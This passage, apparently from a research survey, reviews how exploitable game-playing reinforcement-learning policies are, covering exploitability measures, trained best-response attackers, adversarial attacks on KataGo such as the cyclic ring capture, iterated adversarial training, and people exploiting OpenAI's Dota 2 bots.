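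In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) used a population of adversaries to harden policies for single-agent control tasks. The adversaries disturbed how the environment responded to the agent's actions. According to Czempin and Gleave, the population reduced overfitting to particular adversaries and improved results on held-out conditions, but the benefit of adding adversaries began to shrink at fairly small population sizes.

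Three differences between the experiments could explain why Laser Tag benefited from larger populations. An adversary that can only make small disturbances to an environment probably has fewer distinct strategies than an opponent in a two-player game. Vinitsky and colleagues divided a fixed amount of training among their adversaries, so each one learned less as the population grew. They also tested policies against adversaries from other training runs, whereas Czempin and Gleave trained new attackers against each finished policy.

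Czempin and Gleave expect that the number of opponents a policy needs will depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many situations can arise. They suggest that fewer opponents might be enough if developers trained them to be as different from one another as possible, since the opponents in their study differed only by chance.

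## Measuring how exploitable a finished policy is

Training against more exploiters is worthwhile only if the finished policy then loses less to opponents from outside the league. The table lists four ways to check this, from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Measure | What the developer learns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact exploitability | The most that any opponent can gain | A game small enough to search completely |
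| Trained best response | An amount that at least one opponent can gain | A new attacker trained against the frozen policy |
| Effort needed to attack | How soon one kind of attacker starts to win | Attacks with different budgets |
| Results against a fixed pool | How the policy does against those opponents | A set of existing opponents |

### Exact exploitability

In a small game, a computer can work out the best response to a frozen policy in every situation. If the game has hidden information, the best response depends on what can be inferred from the policy's actions. Suppose a poker policy receives strong and weak hands equally often, and bets with every strong hand and half of its weak ones. After a bet, the chance that it holds a weak hand is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. If calling wins 3 chips against a weak hand and loses 1 against a strong one, a call earns 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 of a chip on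 average. Folding earns nothing, so the best response is to call.

An exact calculation repeats this step for every situation the opponent could face, working back from the end of the game, then does the same for the other seat. Most researchers have done this only in very small games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 situations as the players see them. Rudolph and colleagues wrote faster software for five games with between 6 million and 27 million situations each. The calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

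One of the five games is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex on a 3-by-3 board, both with hidden moves and each under two sets of rules. A player who tries to take an occupied cell chooses again under one set and loses the turn under the other.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven training methods on these games. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, which took 5,250 runs. They then retrained the best five combinations with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best result out of 150 runs is partly luck.

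| Method | How it trains | Exploitability after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and MMD | Self-play with policy-gradient updates, which make successful actions more likely | Lowest overall, and similar to one another |
| R-NaD | Self-play with a changing penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy | Close to the best in some cases, usually higher |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Best responses to an average policy | Close to the best in some cases, usually higher |
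| PSRO | Best responses to a meta-game equilibrium | Largely uncompetitive |
| ESCHER | Raises the probability of actions that would have done better in past play | Uncompetitive in every game |

PSRO did find an equilibrium in some runs of one Hex game. This was probably easier because the first player in that game has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a single best response can be an equilibrium policy.

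PSRO and neural fictitious self-play may struggle partly because they converge slowly. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses and no neural networks. In one variant of tic-tac-toe, its exploitability was still 0.29 after 512 rounds, while a method that adjusts every decision separately had reached 0.0005. Few developers could run that many rounds of reinforcement learning.

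### Why regularized self-play can work

MMD, short for magnetic mirror descent, shows most directly how the three leading methods keep a policy somewhat random and limit each update. Write q for the average payoff of each action against the current opponent. The next policy π is the one that maximizes

(average of q under π) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy),

where KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ and ρ is a reference policy, such as one that chooses all actions equally often. The first term favours winning, the second favours staying near the reference and the third favours small steps.

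Suppose a policy trains against itself in rock-paper-scissors with α = 0.2 and step size η = 0.5. Near the uniform policy, each update reduces the distance to uniform by about 5%, so play spirals in to the equilibrium. With α = 0 and the same η, each update increases the distance by about 4%, and play spirals outwards. Play also spirals outwards with α = 0.2 if η is above about 1.4, because the updates overshoot.

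This example is favourable because the reference policy is also the equilibrium. If equilibrium play uses some actions much more than others, a constant pull towards uniform play leaves the policy slightly too random. The developer has to choose a pull strong enough to stop the cycling without adding much error.

PPO and PPG use an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that acts much like the second term. In the experiments, bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability. Popular software libraries set the bonus between 0 and 0.01 by default, which may be why PPO did badly in earlier comparisons.

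Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of their five games are similar. Preliminary experiments suggested that every method would keep improving after 10 million steps. The researchers expected policy-gradient methods to do well and tuned all the methods themselves, so they published every run for others to check.

They did not test league training, but their results show that a developer should compare any league with well-tuned self-play on the same computing budget, because some of the league's benefit may come from regularization. AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from the imitation policy has the same form as the second term of MMD, with human play as the reference. A league may still help in a game like StarCraft, where the main difficulty is discovering strategies. In these five games, random exploration probably finds most of the useful moves.

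### Training a best response

Exact calculation is impossible in Go or in no-limit Texas hold'em, so the developer has to train an attacker instead. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, built a general method that combines reinforcement learning with search. It uses a copy of the frozen policy and chooses each move as follows:

1. Use the policy's action probabilities to calculate how likely each possible hidden state is, as in the poker example.
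2. Draw one of these states at random and simulate play from there, with the frozen policy choosing the target's moves.
3. Use a neural network to estimate how good the resulting position is for the attacker.
4. After many simulations, choose a move based on how often the search tried each one.

The network then learns from the search's choices and the results of finished games, which makes later searches more accurate. If the attacker can only observe the target's actions, it can train a model to predict them and search with that model. This may weaken the attack, but its winnings against the target are still genuine.

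The researchers first tested the method where they knew how much a perfect best response would win. Against approximate equilibrium policies in seven small games, the attacker won between 94.9% and 99.9% of that amount. Against a random player in limit hold'em, it won about 90%, while local best response, an older poker-specific attack that looks only a short way ahead, won about 65%.

Results varied much more against a stronger target, Slumbot, a competitive program for no-limit hold'em. The table shows how much different attacks won from it, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The new method played against a reconstruction of the 2016 program, while the older attack played against the original.

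| Attack | Winnings |
|---|---|
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes | 763 |
| New method, two bet sizes | 1,259 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes, no betting or raising in the first two rounds | 3,763 |
| Local best response, two bet sizes, no betting or raising in the first two rounds | 4,020 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750. From the first result alone, a developer might have concluded that Slumbot was about as exploitable as that player. Restricting the same attack in one way raised its winnings about fivefold, and the newer, more general method did not find a weakness that large.

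### What a failed attack shows

Every attack gives a lower bound on exploitability. If an attacker a earns u(a, π) against the policy π, then

expl(π) ≥ u(a, π) − v,

because the best response earns at least as much as a does. In a symmetric game without draws, where equilibrium play wins half the time, an attacker that wins 60% of games proves an exploitability of at least 0.1 in win probability. An attacker that wins 40% proves nothing new, because exploitability can never be below zero. Ten such attackers don't prove anything more than one, although they may make a large weakness seem less likely if they searched in different ways.

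The bound can depend heavily on how the attacker is trained. Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go programs built like DeepMind's AlphaZero. Attackers trained from scratch won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. The researchers then started an attacker against a target that searched only one position before each move, and raised the number of positions in stages to the full 800. This attacker won around 90% of games.

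The version that lost only 20% of games to the first attackers had won 23% of its games against the other version. As with the two versions of Hyperborean, the program that looked more exploitable did better head-to-head. The exploitability ranking is tentative because it compares two lower bounds from attacks that the researchers later improved.

Exploiters from training are a poor test of how exploitable the finished policy is. Suppose a league's exploiters have found twelve weaknesses and the main agent has learned to defend against all of them. Replaying those exploiters will reveal no weaknesses, whether none or a hundred remain. The saved exploiters also learned to beat earlier versions of the agent, so none is a best response to the final one.

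To test a finished policy, a developer needs held-out exploiters, which train only after the policy is frozen. If the developer uses one to improve the policy, the next test needs a new one. Held-out exploiters should also differ from the league's exploiters in their learning algorithm and starting point, or they may miss the same attacks. It also helps to run the attack on a policy with a known flaw, because an attacker that cannot find that flaw is too weak to give useful evidence about the finished policy.

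### Measuring the effort of an attack

Two policies can have the same exploitability even if one is much harder to attack. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared a player who always folds with a rough approximation of equilibrium. Their exact exploitabilities were almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to beat the second. Czempin and Gleave's experiments also showed that hardening can make a policy harder to attack without preventing the attack.

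*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) measured the effort needed to exploit a policy by limiting what the attacker knew. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game about alliances and territory, and in the no-press version players cannot send messages. One attacker played against six copies of the same policy, so an attacker as strong as the policy would score one seventh, or about 14%.

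On each turn, the attacker sampled possible moves, tested them against sampled moves by its opponents and chose the one with the best estimated result. The strongest attackers used the target's own estimates of who was winning and reached a 48% win rate. A weaker attacker used estimates from a separate training run and only a few samples of how the target plays.

As the policies trained, the weaker attacker became less successful, but the success of the strongest attack the researchers found hardly changed. Training had made the policies harder to exploit for an attacker who had observed them only briefly, without removing the weakness that a better-informed attacker could use.

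### Ratings and exploitability in Street Fighter

A new exploiter beat a league-trained agent about 94% of the time in Street Fighter II. In the original paper, *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play matches in which both sides control the same character, Ryu. The study is also a chapter in *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 doctoral thesis.

The population-based methods started from a policy trained with PPO against the game's hardest built-in opponent. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side of the screen. The researchers then ran the new-exploiter test on the highest-rated agent from each method, training every exploiter with PPO. In each column of the table, the first figure is for the agent on the left and the second is for the agent on the right.

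| Method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against the built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two PPO agents learning against each other | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one agent learning more slowly | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
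| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left, the league's best agent was rated 600 points above the best agent from plain two-player training, a gap that normally means winning about 97% of games. The league had trained for about 14 times as many steps, yet the exploiter's win rate against the two agents differed by only 2 percentage points. With three seeds per method and standard deviations of up to 5 percentage points, the experiment does not show which of the multi-agent methods was least exploitable.

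All of them were close to the maximum exploitability. If equilibrium play wins half the games, that maximum is 0.5 in win probability, and a 94% win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.44. Within the league, one main agent had beaten nearly every player from the other side by a wide margin, so this weakness was hard to see from the league's results. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as holding a defensive posture and timing low kicks.

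The league was much smaller than AlphaStar's and used no human games. Li and colleagues also set PPO's entropy bonus to zero for every method. Rudolph and colleagues later found that much larger bonuses worked best in their games. A larger league, or well-regularized self-play, might therefore have done better in the same game.

### A misleading reward for drone swarms

A new exploiter can still give a misleading measure of exploitability if the payoff is wrong. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained a simulated swarm of 25 drones to reach a target defended by interceptors and air-defence sites. Jiang trained one swarm policy with PSRO and another against a fixed, scripted defence, then froze each policy and trained a new defender against it.

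The PSRO policy initially appeared about ten times less exploitable, but the comparison measured only small differences in how the two swarms avoided the target. Both policies had learned to stay away from it because the reward penalized drones for coming within detection range of the defences, and the drones had no direct information about where the target was.

Jiang corrected the reward and gave the drones the direction of the target. The new defenders then earned an average of −0.39 (standard deviation 1.08) against the policy trained on a scripted defence and +0.24 (standard deviation 0.31) against the PSRO policy. The PSRO policy had looked better before these changes, but now looked slightly worse.

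These figures are hard to interpret even after the correction. They are the defenders' raw rewards, and nobody knows what a defender would earn at equilibrium in this game, so a score near zero does not mean a policy is close to unexploitable. Each defender trained for only 80 updates, and each average covers 20 games. In the main tests, the full PSRO method completed the mission in at most 1% of games, so defenders had little successful play to disrupt.

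### Testing a Liar's Poker agent

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, more carefully measured Solly, an agent for a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all the hands. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder wins one unit from each of them if the bid was correct and pays each one unit if not. The bidder may first replace the challenged bid with a higher one.

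The researchers saved versions of Solly throughout training and trained a new attacker against each version for each position in the bidding order. In the three-player game, an attacker facing two copies of Solly won about 1 unit per round against a very early version and 0.25 against later ones. The attacker's position made no clear difference. An attacker with a network four times as wide did no better, but the researchers still described the result as a lower bound on Solly's exploitability.

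The attackers also revealed more than matches against people did. The table shows Solly's results in the two-player game.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −4 | 10 |
| Trained attacker | 1,000 | 44% | −12 | 3 |

In the three-player game, Solly won 17 units per 100 hands against pairs of elite players, with a standard error of 15, so from these matches alone it could be better or worse than its opponents. The attacker won about 25 units per 100 hands against two copies of Solly. That result is four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of a real weakness.

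The check with a larger network rules out only one way the attack might have been too weak. Each attacker trained for 1 million steps with a single algorithm, whereas Solly had trained on billions of hands. A longer attack or a different algorithm might win more.

The three-player test also leaves out opponents who help each other. When Solly played against two copies of OpenAI's o3 language model, it lost 3 units per 100 rounds, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. Dewey and colleagues think the copies colluded unintentionally, because both bid in the same predictable way and each bid revealed information the other copy could use. Two attackers trained as a team might gain much more from Solly than a single attacker can, so low exploitability against one attacker doesn't guarantee low exploitability against two.

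## Attack and defence in Go

Go is a favourable game for testing whether a hardened policy can withstand new attackers, because the best programs play far better than any person and an optimal policy would not need to randomise. Researchers have attacked one leading program, KataGo, after each of several attempts to harden it, using a method first used on simulated robots.

### Attacks on simulated robots

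*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacks on simulated robots mentioned earlier. The targets had trained by self-play against old versions of their opponents. The researchers attacked frozen copies of the targets because developers of safety-critical systems usually avoid retraining a model after validation, in case it develops new faults.

In a game where a blocker has to stop a runner, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of the time without ever standing up. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner and replayed the games with the same policies.

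| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, the ordinary blocker did better, as expected, but the attacker lost almost every game. The attacker had so far been winning through the effect of its posture on the runner's network, not by physically blocking it. An unfamiliar posture alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

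The researchers then trained the runner against this attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But new attackers trained against the hardened runner won at least as often as the original had. The new attackers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the original had made the runner fall without touching it.

Gleave and colleagues thought that hardening had removed one kind of weakness and might work better on a larger scale. They proposed continually adding new agents to a pool of opponents and training each for a long time against a fixed target, which is close to league training.

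### A weak player that beats KataGo

The robots were not especially capable, so stronger policies might not have had such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Before each move it searches ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

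The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as Timbers and colleagues' attackers did. It started with random weights, so the researchers first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they matched it with later versions and then let KataGo search more.

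The first attack exploited a scoring rule. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A simple rule worked because the researchers could state the mistake exactly.

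They repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but searching ten million steps can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), about 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo.

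The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Under the spinning-top model described earlier, such cycles should become rare among the strongest players, yet this one includes a program stronger than any human.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the attack does not depend on a flaw unique to one network. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

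People had been playing and analysing games with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until a trained attacker did.

### The encircled group

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control the larger area. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

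The attack, which the researchers call the cyclic attack, goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo can surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties.
4. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the group inside it, but plays elsewhere.
5. The attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

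A human amateur would see the danger and capture the inside group in time. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can keep predicting a win with high confidence for many moves after the ring can no longer be saved. Wang and colleagues found that it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the ring was captured.

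Search does not reliably correct the mistake because the move that loses the ring can come long before the capture. KataGo has to search as far as the capture to detect the danger, but its network keeps rating the positions along the way as safe, so the search explores other moves instead.

### Training on known attack positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won only about 6% of games against the network without search, and none of 50 when the network used 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against hardened versions of KataGo. The retrained attacker still used a cyclic attack, and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps.

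The developers added more positions as people found new versions of the attack, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked two later networks. The original attacker never beat the hardened network, but after retraining it won up to 92% of games. The table gives the results of retrained cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more.

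| KataGo network | Win rate at 4,096 steps | Win rate at 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The May 2024 network had trained on attack positions for about 4.7 times as long as the May 2023 network, measured by training data. The rising win rates don't prove that the newer network was easier to attack, because the attackers had different amounts and kinds of training. But the extra hardening clearly had not removed the weakness.

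Between the last two tests, KataGo's developer added positions from the newest attacks to the training data. The cyclic attacker that had won 65% of games against the December network then won only 3% against the May 2024 network. The attacker in the last row of the table came from a further 293 GPU-days of training, starting from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network. It builds a larger ring than the earlier attackers.

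Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. They took an early version of the original attacker, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December network. It won 91% of games at 512 search steps, and its training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

In the "gift attack", KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit. It would normally capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. The delay lets the attacker save a group that KataGo should have captured. The attack was much less successful beyond about 1,000 search steps. After the developer added examples of it to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games at 512 steps.

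### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions cover only attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the search, starting from the original KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. Each round had two stages:

1. Train KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest attacker in 18% of its games, and against itself in the rest.
2. Freeze KataGo and continue training the attacker until it wins often enough or uses up its budget.

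Each new KataGo network learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 search steps. It also kept its defences against earlier attackers, probably because their games remained in its training data. The final network was therefore very robust against every attacker used in hardening.

The researchers then tested the finished network against three attackers not used in its training. One came from a ninth round of the existing series. The other two were new and were trained against the finished network without access to the networks from earlier rounds.

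| Attacker | Starting point | Total GPU-days | 512 steps | 4,096 steps | 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | Eighth attacker | 7,337 | – | 59% | 42% |
| Fresh "atari" attacker | Early version, before the cyclic attack | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | – |
| Fresh "stall" attacker | Original cyclic attacker | 2,434 | 91% | 5% | – |

All three used cyclic attacks. The atari attacker is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent could capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while leading KataGo to build a long ring out of normally strong shapes. At the critical moment, KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the attacker's stones, but it connects two of its own stones instead and loses the whole ring.

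The low win rates at 4,096 steps are weak evidence of safety. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on this defence, describes the network as easy to attack until it uses a lot of search, and the ninth attacker shows that weaknesses remain even then. The fresh attackers might also have improved suddenly with more training, as the original cyclic attacker did after making little progress for several hundred GPU-days.

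The atari attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the defender, but most of the defender's computation went into KataGo's original training, before hardening began. Hardening added about 6,600 GPU-days, including the computation for the attackers used in it. The atari attacker used 21% as much as that. An attacker still has the advantage, but it is smaller when measured against hardening alone.

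Hardening also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go, though it remained clearly superhuman. When both networks used 4,096 steps, the original beat the final hardened one in 66% of games.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs were probably all built on convolutional networks, which process a board by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on a large ring. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the mistake.

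Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program entirely by self-play. It won two of three games against professional players. The original cyclic attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 steps. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

A position on a smaller, 11-by-11 board shows the error clearly. Black is winning because White's ring is doomed, but with 512 search steps the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers broke the ring by swapping one stone, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 steps, the program evaluated the original position correctly.

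These results make it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness, although a deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that never builds rings on purpose does not learn how to attack them, so its opponent, a copy of itself, never learns to defend them.

Later designs have combined convolutional and transformer networks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes ResTNet, which alternates the two kinds of layer and handles circular patterns better. Tseng and colleagues report that an earlier study of this design found it more robust on a set of known cyclic positions, but still vulnerable. That test did not include an attacker trained to beat the network.

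KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its public training site, training with the new models was going well in September 2026. Given the earlier result, this change may not make KataGo safe from cyclic attacks.

### What hardening bought

Hardening worked very well against attacks that KataGo had encountered in training. It also took relatively little compute once an attack was available. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The attackers needed more because they had to discover new ways of causing mistakes, while the defender only had to learn from examples.

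New attacks took more compute to train, but mainly when KataGo searched a lot. The original attacker used 2,223 GPU-days to reach a 97% win rate at 4,096 search steps. After nine rounds of hardening, the series of attackers had used 7,337 GPU-days and won 59% of games at the same setting. But at 256 steps, the atari attacker was winning over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original attacker had needed to learn to exploit unhardened KataGo.

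Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins at a chosen rate. Experiments can only give an upper limit on it, because someone may find an attack that needs less computation. The figure also depends on what the attacker can see. If the weights are public, anyone can win about half the games without training by playing a copy of the policy.

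Hardening also made the attacks harder for people to carry out, though not consistently. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, describes how Pelrine tried to copy the attacks on the December 2023 network without computer help. The cyclic attack trained against that network failed more than 20 times before it worked against KataGo at 512 search steps. The later version with a larger ring worked at 4,096 steps on the third attempt. Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single search step.

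None of the defences met another of Tseng and colleagues' standards, that a program should never lose through a mistake an ordinary human player would avoid. In each of these attacks, an amateur who took over at the right moment could have saved the position. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still lose games that a much weaker player would have won.

### Why the defences did not generalise

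People see the cyclic attacks as variations on one idea. Someone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the rest by counting liberties and capturing the inside group in time. KataGo's networks learned defences against particular versions, but these did not reliably work against others.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer explains that cyclic fights come in a huge number of kinds. The ring may have a large eye (an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive), a small one or none. The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture another group, making eyes, or both, and its connections may be loose or solid. These four features alone give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the liberties of each group.

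Ordinary fights in Go are as varied as rings, but the network plays them constantly in self-play. It gets little practice with rings because they rarely come up. An attacker that finds one winning version gains nothing by looking for others. The developer expects each attacker to settle on one or two of the many weaknesses, more or less by chance.

The attackers in the nine rounds fit this description. Some used a small inside group and others a large one, and several relied on ko, a fight in which players repeatedly recapture single stones. The ninth settled on a compact diamond shape. Each round trained KataGo against the latest shape, but many others remained untested.

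The gift attack has a different cause. In almost every position, the exact superko rule makes no difference to the best move, and the shape used in the attack is usually harmless. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when the rule did. The network had probably learned a shortcut that works in nearly every ordinary game. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, which explains why search corrects it more easily than a cyclic mistake.

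The defended networks still shared some weaknesses. The ninth attacker had trained only against the network from the nine-round experiment, which had trained against learned attackers, yet it won 36% of games at 4,096 steps against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on hand-picked positions.

### How far this tests league training

The nine-round defence resembles a league with one main agent and one exploiter that take turns learning. It differs from the AlphaStar league in ways that could matter:

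| | Nine-round KataGo defence | AlphaStar league |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters learning at the same time | 1 | 9 |
| Starting point for a new attack | Previous attacker | Often a policy that imitates people |
| Main agent's opponents | Itself in 82% of games, the latest attacker in 18% | Current main agents and saved players of every kind |
| Exploiters' share of the training computation | 95%, excluding KataGo's original training | 75% |

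The most important difference is the single line of attackers. Each continued from the last, so it began with a strategy that had recently worked and could keep modifying it. Training therefore put little pressure on it to find something like the gift attack, which Tseng and colleagues found by returning to an early version. A league that trained exploiters from several starting points might have found more kinds of weakness during training.

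The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 also got stuck. They did poorly against networks that used even 16 search steps, and the researchers had to limit the attackers' training. The next defender then learned from a weak opponent. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that such rounds may have taught the defender little, so nine rounds of stronger attacks might have produced a more robust network.

Greater diversity might still not be enough. The atari attacker started from the same early version as the gift attacker and found another cyclic attack. If there are thousands of distinct weaknesses, adding a few exploiters would leave most of them in place unless the network learned a general rule from the examples. Czempin and Gleave's small-game experiments showed gains from larger populations, but those games had far fewer strategies to cover.

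Compute is another obstacle. If Tseng and colleagues had trained ten attackers in every round instead of one, with the same average compute per attacker, the attackers would have needed about 51,000 GPU-days, more than twice their estimate for training the original KataGo network. They therefore suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute, so that a defender can train against many more of them.

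The Go experiments are strong evidence against relying on one line of exploiters, but only indirect evidence about a large, diverse league. Tseng and colleagues name PSRO as an untried defence. They also mention DeepNash, a self-play method that approximates equilibrium in the board game Stratego. Wang and colleagues had suggested that populations of agents might be more robust than self-play, though they would require more computation. Any such league would need testing against held-out exploiters.

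Tseng and colleagues also suggest an online defence, which would update KataGo while attackers were still learning to beat it. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe a more limited feature from October 2025. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a good move that it had overlooked, the program can store the finding and use it when the user returns to an earlier position. The feature was experimental, off by default and meant to help people analyse games. It shows how a program can correct some blind spots during use without changing its network's weights.

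## Frozen game-playing systems against human opponents

Attackers could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and one expert learned to beat it without computer help. Public tests of other game-playing systems varied widely in how much people could practise against the same version.

| Test | Practice against one version | Changes during the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot, 2017 | A few games for each professional, then over 1,000 games for visitors to an event | New versions between professional matches | Beat leading professionals, then lost to three kinds of trick |
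| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Four days, with about two games per team on average | Probably none | Won 7,215 games and lost 42 |
| AlphaStar on Battle.net, 2019 | Very little, because opponents did not know whom they faced | None in the final test | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Libratus, 2017 | 20 days, with about 30,000 hands per player | Repairs overnight | Beat four poker professionals |

### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

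In the video game Dota 2, two teams, normally of five players, try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy. In 2017 OpenAI trained a bot for the one-on-one version, mostly by self-play.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's matches during that year's world championship. On Monday it beat three current or former professionals 3–0, 3–0 and 2–1. It then beat the top player Arteezy 10–0 on Wednesday, the one-on-one specialist Sumail 6–0 on Thursday and the former world champion Dendi 2–0 on Friday.

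These players had little time to study any one version, because OpenAI kept improving the bot between matches. Several had predicted that Sumail would work out how to beat it. Sumail lost all six games to Thursday's version and called it unbeatable, but won two of three against Wednesday's.

The bot's one loss on Monday was to a professional called Pajkatt, who won by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, much earlier than usual. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. Pajkatt in effect served as a human exploiter, since OpenAI then added the purchase to the options available in training.

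OpenAI then let visitors to an event play the bot and try to beat it by any means. In more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of trick that worked:

- A player could lead the bot's creeps away as they appeared, collecting dozens of them in a chase around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- Two cheap items made a player's hero faster than the bot's at the start, which allowed a quick first kill. The player then needed only one more.
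- A skilled player could kill the bot at the very start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

The professionals had played about 30 games in total across several versions, so the visitors had far more chances to find a weakness. OpenAI did not say how often each trick worked, but it expected it could fix all three the same way it had fixed the early wand.

### OpenAI Five's public trial

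OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, played the full five-against-five game with a restricted set of heroes and items. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). During ten months of training, the system played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

OpenAI Five trained only against versions of itself, without the exploiter agents used in AlphaStar's league. The researchers varied the heroes and the items they bought from game to game so that the system would meet a wider range of situations.

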